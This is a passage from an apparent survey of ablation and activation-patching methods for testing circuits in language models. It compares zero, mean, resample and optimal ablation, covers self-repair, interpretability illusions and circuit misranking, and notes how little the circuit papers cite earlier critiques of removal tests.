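The numerator of the fraction is the circuit's shortfall, and a lower score for the fully ablated model makes the same shortfall a smaller fraction. A harsher ablation usually lowers the circuit's score as well, so the percentage can move either way. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which of the three numbers changed.

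Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this formula together with a matching one for completeness. If $\overline{C}$ is the model with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness. In the first example above, if the model scored 0.8 with the circuit removed, completeness would be 0.3 / 3.0, or 10%. Wang and colleagues' completeness test was stricter because it covered the removal of any set of heads, not just the whole circuit. Completeness resembles comprehensiveness in tests on text, just as faithfulness resembles sufficiency.

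### Optimal ablation

Instead of choosing a replacement value by convention, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the one that does the least damage. They ask how well the model could have performed without a given component, and replace the component's activation with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_A(X, a), M(X)\right)\right].$$

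Here $M_A(X, a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the original output. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the mean.

They argue that a replacement can hurt a model by deleting information about the input and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation resampled from a prompt about a baseball player spoofs the model into answering "baseball". A replacement can also contradict the remaining components and push later activations into states the model wasn't trained on.

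Replacing an activation with any constant deletes the same information about the current input, as does replacing it with one drawn at random without regard to that input. The average loss over random draws can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, so optimal ablation, which uses that constant, does at most as much damage as zero, mean or ordinary resample ablation. Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from those methods to spoofing.

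The extra damage was large on the IOI task. The table compares how much each method increased the loss when Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. "Paired prompt" means resampling activations from the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with paired prompt |
|---|---|---|
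| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, about 90% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Using a paired prompt comes close to the optimum, but it works only if suitable pairs can be constructed, and it removes less information because the paired prompt shares most of its words with the original. The correlations show that zero ablation changes which components look important, as well as how important they look.

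Optimal ablation also gives small circuits better scores. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the lowest loss Li and Janson reached with this method was 32% lower than with paired prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampling. They also compared circuits that researchers had found by hand with the best ones their algorithm found. With optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found one, while with the other methods even smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85% lower.

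Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because careful manual work should already have found the important components. They are assuming that the hand-made circuits are right, which is part of what a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

They also repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, replacing the subject with an optimised constant instead of adding noise to it. The effects became more concentrated. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the most that any group of five attention layers recovered with noise was 20.2%. In groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little, the average effect fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant also reduced the right answer's probability further than noise did (to 8.7%, against 12.3%), which fits the earlier calculation that noise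 leaves much of the subject recoverable.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may not eliminate spoofing, since every possible value might give the model some information. The best constants also depend on which other components are ablated. ACDC would have to optimise them again for every candidate circuit, which would take too much computation, so Li and Janson designed a search that trains the constants and selects the edges together. Because the constants are trained, some of a circuit's good score may come from them. Although they can't encode the current input, they can encode what all the inputs have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

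Optimal ablation can also miss components that the model uses. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that switches to a backup when one component outputs zero. If the backup works well, optimal ablation would set that component's output to zero, and the component would look unimportant. This correctly describes how well the model could do without the component, but not whether the model normally relies on it.

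### A benchmark with an insertion curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to standardise the test and compare methods for finding circuits. They argue that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task, so they give every prompt a fixed partner and take the replacement activations from it. They also score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary cutoff.

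If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any difference from the full model, and its best score is 0. To score well on CMD, a circuit should therefore also include components that work against the right answer, like the opposing heads in the IOI circuit.

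CPR is in effect the insertion score from image classification. A method ranks the edges, and the test restores them in that order to a model whose activations have been replaced with those from another prompt, then measures the area under the resulting curve. CPR has the same problems as the insertion score, including the choice of fill and the spacing of the steps.

The activations used to replace ablated components affect which score counts as 0% faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define $m$ as the logit difference between the right answer and the partner prompt's answer. If every component has its activation from the partner prompt, the model gives the partner prompt's answer. Suppose this lowers $m$ from 3.5 to −3.5. A circuit with no preference between the two answers has an $m$ of 0, so its faithfulness is 3.5 / 7.0, or 50%.

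Mueller and colleagues test small circuits at closely spaced sizes, so each adds little to the area that CMD measures. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything with 10% or more, its CMD would be only 0.075, which would look excellent next to the score of around 0.7 for random rankings. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, while the circuit that ACDC found for the task with years had 68. MIB is therefore better at comparing overall rankings of edges than at judging circuits small enough for a person to study.

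Mueller and colleagues also compared ablations for finding circuits. They used edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each edge instead of swapping the edges one by one. The first three columns below give CMD, where lower is better. The last column is for a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It measures how well the edge scores separate that circuit from the rest of the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

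| Ablation used to find the circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Paired prompts mostly did best on CMD, sometimes by a wide margin. But the benchmark also uses paired prompts to evaluate every circuit, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result partly for that reason. Covert and colleagues found the same circularity with handwritten digits. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on an ablation, paired prompts did slightly worse than the other two. This is a small difference in one model, but it suggests that much of the advantage comes from using the same ablation to find circuits and to test them.

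The comparison isn't quite fair to optimal ablation either. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues optimised the constants beforehand instead of training them together with the circuit. Even this simpler version was too slow for their larger models.

### Ablation methods in 2026

Papers from 2026 still use different ablation methods, but several repeat their main experiments with a second one. Arora and colleagues use averages to study the circuits of individual neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, and find that about 200 neurons are enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They also claim that the neurons inside MLP layers give smaller circuits than other parts of the model do, and that RelP, a descendant of layer-wise relevance propagation, finds better circuits than integrated gradients. Both claims held when they repeated the tests with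 zeros on unpaired data.

Li and Subramani did the reverse, using zero ablation first and mean ablation as a check. For every pair of tasks, they ablated one task's circuit, tested the model on the other task, and compared the fall in accuracy under the two methods. The correlation between the methods was 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, and 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits of neurons, depending on how they found the circuits.

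Their conclusion depends on the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. These are the average gaps in percentage points:

| Circuits | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, found with integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, found with RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, found with integrated gradients | 29.4 | 36.1 |
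| Neurons, found with RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The numbers change, but circuits of neurons are far more specific to their task with either method. The contrast is so large that this was a fairly easy test to pass. Ablating several whole MLP layers may also ruin a model regardless of the replacement value. Li and Subramani didn't repeat the experiments with resampling.

Closer comparisons are more sensitive to the ablation method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup components in the IOI circuit, reports that its ranking of heads was stable whether it replaced their outputs with zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise. But the score of its baseline, which ablates one head at a time, rose from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with averages. Comparing a new method with this baseline only under zero ablation could therefore make the new method look much better.

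*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little data, uses mean ablation, with zero ablation as a check but not for choosing circuits. Faithfulness varied more with zero ablation. In one Llama model, a comparison method had the highest faithfulness for several languages, yet ablating the heads it selected harmed performance much less than ablating the paper's own circuit. The paper suggests that the high faithfulness may reflect redundant heads, or the removal of heads that interfere with the task.

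*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) replaces ablated values with values resampled from paired prompts because, with zeros, one couldn't tell whether the edge mattered or the input was just unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues raised nearly the same objection to deleting pixels, although Senthil Kumar cites Miller and colleagues for it.

The robustness checks in these papers mostly change the replacement value, which is only one of Miller and colleagues' six choices. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed the type of component instead. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. They then tested each circuit with only the edges ACDC had selected, and again with every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, which is closer to how most studies test circuits. Keeping the extra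 edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, testing at the level of edges had raised the score, so researchers can't assume that this choice always shifts scores in the same direction.

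## When ablation changes what the remaining circuit computes

A circuit's score depends on the ablation method partly because the remaining components keep computing. They receive unusual inputs and may produce unusual outputs, in which case the test measures a model that no longer works as it did before ablation. Early evidence of this problem came in 2023, when researchers found that later layers can make up for a missing one and that a patch can act through a path the model doesn't normally use.

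### Later layers make up for missing ones

Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads take over in the IOI circuit when they ablated the name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, a team at Google DeepMind looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

"The Hydra Effect" measures each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and the later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

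When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the top answer, now lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout during training taught GPT-2 to compensate, but Chinchilla 7B compensated too, and it was trained without dropout.

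In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda extended this from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text, across several model families. They define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

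Some of this repair involves no response from any other head or MLP layer. Before a model converts the residual stream into scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so $S$ falls to some smaller $S'$ and everything that remains gets amplified. The change in the right token's score is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

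where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 10, the ablation removes a contribution of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, and they treat that figure as a rough indication.

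The replacement value affects how LayerNorm rescales the rest of the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation amplified the rest of the stream every time, mean ablation did so on 98.75% of tokens, and resampling did so on 90.66%. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even when the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves by design, but came to suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of pushing the model off-distribution. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the LayerNorm scale during ablation.

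Ablation can still measure a head's effect correctly when self-repair occurs. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda count the other $0.7x$ as self-repair, and they found small sets of neurons that behave this way. But $0.3x$ is the head's true net effect in the intact model, and the direct effect of $x$ overstates it.

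They aren't very worried that self-repair will interfere with finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually stay in the circuit even if ablation somewhat underestimates their importance. Borderline components are more likely to be left out, as are components on narrow tasks where self-repair fully compensates for the ablation.

### Patches that act through an unused path

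The second warning concerns patches that swap only part of an activation. To test whether a model represents a variable, such as gender, along one direction in a layer's activations, researchers often replace the activation's value along that direction with the value from another input. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed the variable, but do so through what they call a dormant parallel pathway.

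For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the input, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would add it to the output if it changed. Neither entry affects the output on real inputs. Now take the activation (−1, 0) and replace its component along the direction (1, 1) with that of another input's activation, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the output rises by 1. The two activations differ only in the unused first entry, but the swap carries part of that difference into the second entry, which later layers add to the output.

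Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its patches. The dispute is mostly about how often the problem arises and what to call it, and it doesn't rule the problem out. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching, but they ask for further evidence that a direction is the right one.

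### How far patched activations stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, treat dormant pathways as one case of a wider problem. They call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range the model produces naturally, and they show that swapping individual entries almost always creates divergent activations.

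Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Combining the first entry of $(r, 0)$ with the second entry of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each value occurs naturally on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping entries between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if the natural set contains every combination of its entries' values. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition. The same reasoning applies to resampling whole heads if we treat the outputs of all heads as one long activation.

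They also measured divergence in real language models, using three methods:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two groups' average activations;
- sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features;
- Boundless DAS, which learns the directions that represent a variable and swaps the values along them.

For each method, they compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. All three distances exceeded the baseline distance between sets of natural activations. These measurements don't cover zero, mean or resample ablation of heads, so we can't use them to estimate how far an ordinary circuit test moves a model's activations from natural ones.

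A patch that moves an activation a long way isn't necessarily misleading. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing later changes. A patch can also be harmless if it changes only the size of a number and later layers use only the sign.

For a harmful case, consider a layer that computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

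and a decision that depends on the sign of $y$. On every real input, $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so these two cancel and the decision depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with $y = 1$, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with $y = -1$. Resampling only $h_2$ from the second input gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and $y$ becomes −1. The patched model now makes the second input's decision, so a researcher would naturally conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision, which is wrong. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Like the earlier example of two components that the model multiplies, though, it shows that a swap can mislead even when the replacement value is an ordinary one.

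Grant and colleagues also give the example of a small network that distinguishes two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the network classify it as A. For one of the two B inputs, this happens only because the patch activates a hidden unit that is inactive on every real input. When they moved the patched activation back among the averages of natural A activations, the network no longer classified it as A, which they take as confirmation that the patched activation's divergence from natural ones had caused the switch to A.

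The confirmation is weaker than it looks. The corrected activation, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), never occurs naturally. It is the midpoint of the network's only two natural A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The network's formula gives this midpoint a score of 0, but A requires a positive score. The average of A's activations therefore doesn't count as A, which illustrates what can go wrong with mean ablation.

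They propose a remedy for methods like DAS that learn which directions to swap. During training, an additional penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, pulls each patched activation $\hat{h}$ towards $h_{\text{CL}}$, the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

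In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task, using a version of this loss by itself cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. This last result matters most because it suggests that patches with less divergence are closer to isolating what the network uses.

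However, the penalty needs labelled variables and something to train, and a researcher who resamples a fixed set of heads has neither. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they advise reporting the divergence and repeating the test in different contexts.

The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a toolkit for models that score other models' answers, has since turned part of this advice into an automatic check. It flags patched activations that lie far from ordinary ones, and labels them harmful if they have a large effect on the output and harmless if they have a small one. This rule is crude, because a large effect may be real, and Grant and colleagues give an example of a patch that appears harmless until the context changes.

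### Choosing the worse of two circuits

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether these altered conditions can lead researchers to pick the wrong circuit. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the signals the circuit receives, a change they call context distortion.

Their tests cover 14 tasks. Four use pretrained language models: indirect objects (IOI), later years (Greater-Than), Python docstrings and acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small models with known circuits. They compared only circuits of the same size, so neither circuit in a pair could win by being larger. Each circuit received two scores:

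- Validation faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's predicted probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. They calculated it separately with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
- Held-out behaviour is the share of answers on another 100 prompts that match the full model's. For Greater-Than, it is the share of answers that name a later year. They always measured it with resampling, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt.

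A pair is misranked if validation faithfulness favours the circuit with the worse held-out behaviour.

Geng and colleagues first made circuits by hand, to separate the scoring from the search. They replaced some of a published circuit's components, from a single one up to 75%, with random components from outside it. The table shows how many pairs of edited circuits each ablation misranked. The numbers in brackets are the average percentage-point losses in held-out behaviour from choosing the wrong circuit.

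| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstrings | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

They then ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method found. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, and Edge-SP trains a mask that selects edges. These are the shares of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks:

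| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between edited circuits by their zero-ablation scores was slightly worse than choosing at random. But held-out behaviour is itself an ablation score, measured with resampling. The 53.4% is therefore evidence that zero ablation and resampling rank the circuits differently, and Miller and colleagues would reply that the two ablations define different tasks.

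An InterpBench result is harder to dismiss because the correct circuit is known. In task 93, the known circuit matched the full model on 99.9% of held-out answers, while circuits with three-quarters of its edges replaced matched on about 11%. With zero ablation, all 30 of these scrambled circuits scored better on faithfulness than the known one, so the score is no use for recognising the correct circuit. One possible reason is that KL divergence penalises a confident wrong answer much more than an uncertain one, so a working circuit disrupted by zero ablation can score worse than a circuit that barely works.

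### Misranking under resampling

In the resampling results, however, both scores come from circuits that run among resampled signals, so resampling distorts the context in the same way for both. The scores can still differ because they use different prompts and measure different things.

For example, suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1 on ten prompts. One circuit gives "Mary" 0.55 every time. Another gives 0.9 on nine prompts and 0.45 on the tenth. The first circuit matches all ten of the model's answers and the second matches nine, so the first has better held-out behaviour. But the average KL divergence is 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Geng and colleagues would call this a misranking, with a loss of ten percentage points, yet the second circuit seems to describe the model better.

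They acknowledge that the two measures can differ in this way, and repeated the analysis with two other faithfulness scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities. On the circuits from the search methods, these scores misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs under resampling, close to the 18.0% for KL divergence. Across the three ablations, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. The loss was at least five points in only 144 of these, or 0.9% of all comparisons. So the choice of score doesn't explain every misranking, but large errors shared by all three scores are rare.

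Many of the misranked pairs are also nearly tied. Circuits from the search methods lost between 0.9 and 2.0 points on average under resampling. On the IOI task, 100 prompts with three replacements each give 300 answers, so one point is three answers. Geng and colleagues counted misrankings however small the gap, and another sample of prompts might well reverse some of these pairs.

Among the edited circuits, where they report the size of the losses in more detail, resampling misranked 333 of 50,535 pairs (0.7%) by five points or more, compared with 5.9% for mean ablation and 21% for zero ablation. Errors this large were about 30 times as common with zero ablation as with resampling, at least when resampling is also the standard of comparison.

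### Restoring the original signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs from the search methods and put some of the original signals back. They worked as follows:

1. Group the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
2. Pick a random 80% of the groups, and give these connections their normal signals from the intact model instead of the replacements.
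3. Check whether faithfulness now favours the circuit with the better held-out behaviour. Make ten attempts.
4. Repeat with 40, 20, 10 and 5% of the groups, narrowing the search to groups that have already worked.
5. Check the successful restorations on the held-out prompts.

At least one restoration reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component. A circuit's rank can evidently depend on a few signals from outside it, even when the replacements come from real prompts.

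The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Geng and colleagues selected pairs with a loss of at least half a point that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. This sensibly excludes the least stable cases, but the result therefore doesn't estimate how many misrankings in general come from context distortion. Each case also had up to 50 attempts to find a restoration that reversed the ranking. If a random restoration had an even chance of reversing any ranking, at least one of ten independent attempts would almost always succeed. Checking on new prompts guards against a restoration that fits only the first set, but not against a success that comes from making many attempts.

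The obvious control is to restore signals for correctly ranked pairs and count how often the ranking becomes wrong, but the main text doesn't report one. If correct rankings flipped just as often, the experiment would show only that rankings are fragile, not that the original signals favour the better circuit.

Geng and colleagues restored signals when they recalculated faithfulness, but they compared the results with the original ranking of circuits on held-out behaviour, which they had measured with resampled signals. Restoring signals in the held-out test too might have changed which circuit ranked higher. Some restored signals may also carry the answer itself, which the circuit could not have computed alone. They mention this last possibility, and offer restoration as a diagnosis rather than a new way to score circuits.

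### Unstable circuits and certified scores

If small differences between circuits are partly noise, the search for circuits should be unstable too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by repeating the search on sets of prompts drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Across three tasks and three language models, the average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges each would mean about 72 shared edges.

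The instability is already present in the scores of single edges. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of swapping each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and for the faster estimates from EAP it often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact effects isn't necessarily an error, since an edge may matter more on some prompts, and averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean. The larger variation in the estimates is more worrying, as is the use of a cutoff, because a small change in an edge's score can then decide whether the edge is included in the circuit.

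Changing only the replacement value, from average activations to activations from a paired prompt, had a fairly mild effect. For Greater-Than in a small Llama model, EAP-IG found 28 edges with the averages and 16 with the paired prompt. The two circuits' overlap of 0.571 equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits had 24 and 25 edges and shared 24. Méloux and colleagues highlight a much lower overlap of 0.086 for Greater-Than, but they also switched from summing the scores over prompts to taking their median in that comparison. Calculating a separate average for each token position made a large difference by itself, producing a 33-edge circuit that shared only 14 edges with the 28-edge one.

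They recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when the prompts and the intervention change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) deals with the uncertainty in a given circuit's score. A researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score should cover. The method then gives a range for the average score. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this range stays valid however often the researcher checks the results, even if they stop as soon as the results look good. The method can also compare two circuits on the same prompts, which would help separate real misrankings from near-ties, although testing thousands of pairs would require a further correction.

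The guarantee covers only the stated interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the small and large networks still agreed after matching swaps of activations. The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. Agreement fell to 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct for the swaps they measure, but statistics can't determine which kind of swap shows how the network works. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a quantity from knowing that it is the right one to estimate.

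Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted IOI prompts and restored the normal activations of a few heads. Restoring three name movers recovered 96.4% of the normal score on average, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The method certified at least 95% for both. These results are precise, but restoring a few heads is a less strict test than cutting everything outside the circuit, so three heads can score well here without being the whole mechanism.

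The method also needs scores with fixed limits, so Asiaee clips recovery to between 0% and 100%. Asiaee justifies this by saying that extreme values may come from off-distribution interventions rather than meaningful effects. That may be true, but it is also a reason to report them. A patch that recovers 200% of the normal score has probably pushed the model off-distribution, but after clipping it looks like a perfect result.

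## Which warnings reached circuit analysis, and which did not

The main criticisms of removal tests on images and text were in print before Wang and colleagues published the circuit for identifying indirect objects in 2022. Citations suggest that very few of these criticisms reached researchers who ablate circuits. Several of the same ideas appear in circuit papers anyway, because circuit researchers ran into the same problems.

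### What circuit papers cite

Six works on explanations contain most of the relevant criticism: Samek and colleagues on deletion curves, Petsiuk and colleagues on deletion and insertion, Hooker and colleagues on ROAR, Covert and colleagues on replacement values, Hase and colleagues on unfamiliar inputs, and Rong and colleagues on mask leakage. The circuit papers by Wang and colleagues (2022), Conmy and colleagues (2023), Miller and colleagues (2024), Grant and colleagues (2025) and Geng and colleagues (2026) cite none of the six. These five papers are a small sample that leaves out Redwood Research's posts, Li and Janson's paper and the MIB benchmark, but it includes the best-known circuit, a widely used search algorithm and three studies of how ablation can mislead.

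The five papers do cite some research on explanations. Wang and colleagues cite "Attention is not Explanation", a 2019 criticism of using attention weights as explanations. Conmy and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg, as do Miller and colleagues, who take from them the point that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Geng and colleagues cite the original paper on integrated gradients because one of their search methods uses it. Grant and colleagues cite work on counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to an input that would alter the model's decision. Some of that work keeps the changed input close to real data.

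Conmy and colleagues cite Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 paper on removing parts of images, "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation", but only as an example of people calling neural networks black boxes. The citation therefore doesn't prove that the paper influenced their work.

A missing citation proves little about what researchers knew. They can pick up an idea in conversation or from a later paper, and both fields also draw on older work on causation. Covert and colleagues trace removal to John Stuart Mill, and Conmy and colleagues place their work in the tradition of Judea Pearl. Two groups who start from the same idea may well discover the same problems. But a reader who follows the references in these circuit papers won't find ROAD, the symmetric relevance gain or the experiments on mask leakage.

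Circuit analysis papers that raise the objection about unfamiliar activations mostly cite other work in their own field. Conmy and colleagues cite Redwood Research, Miller and colleagues cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Senthil Kumar cites Miller and colleagues.

Methods for scoring parts of a model have crossed over much more easily. Conmy and colleagues adapted a formula that Michel and colleagues had used to choose which attention heads to delete. The importance of a component $C$ is

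$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \left(C(x_i) - C(x'_i)\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial F}{\partial C(x_i)} \right|,$$

where $F$ is the score for the task, $x_i$ is a normal prompt and $x'_i$ is its corrupted version. The formula estimates the effect of swapping in the corrupted activation without actually doing it. If the replacement is zero, $C(x'_i)$ drops out, leaving the activation times its gradient. Apart from the absolute value, this is gradient × input, one of the heatmap methods that Tomsett and colleagues tested, applied inside the network. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation have also been turned into ways of finding circuits. So circuit researchers borrowed the methods without most of the literature on how to test them.

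A few people have worked in both fields. Himabindu Lakkaraju co-wrote a paper on faithfulness and plausibility that Miller and colleagues cite, and later co-wrote a position paper by Zhang and colleagues that calls for bringing the fields together. Andreas Madsen worked on Recursive ROAR and on training language models with masked text, and is now at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models. The company's paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites Hooker and colleagues for the point that common replacement values are out of distribution.

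### One framework for three kinds of attribution

The position paper by Zhang and colleagues is the most explicit attempt to connect the fields. It covers three kinds of attribution, which assign a model's output to input features, training examples or model components. The score is $\phi_i(x)$ for input feature $i$, $\psi_j(x)$ for training example $j$ and $\gamma_k(x)$ for component $k$.

They then sort existing methods by technique. RISE and occlusion, which hide parts of an image, share a row with causal tracing, path patching and ACDC. SHAP appears next to Neuron Shapley. Methods that learn which pixels to hide share a row with methods that learn which parts of a network to cut. LIME's counterpart is COAR, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing components.

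This is good evidence that the methods are related and a reason to expect related failures, but it doesn't establish that each failure carries over to circuits. That depends on details that a classification by technique leaves out, such as whether anything is retrained and whether the same parts are removed for every input.

### The warnings and their counterparts

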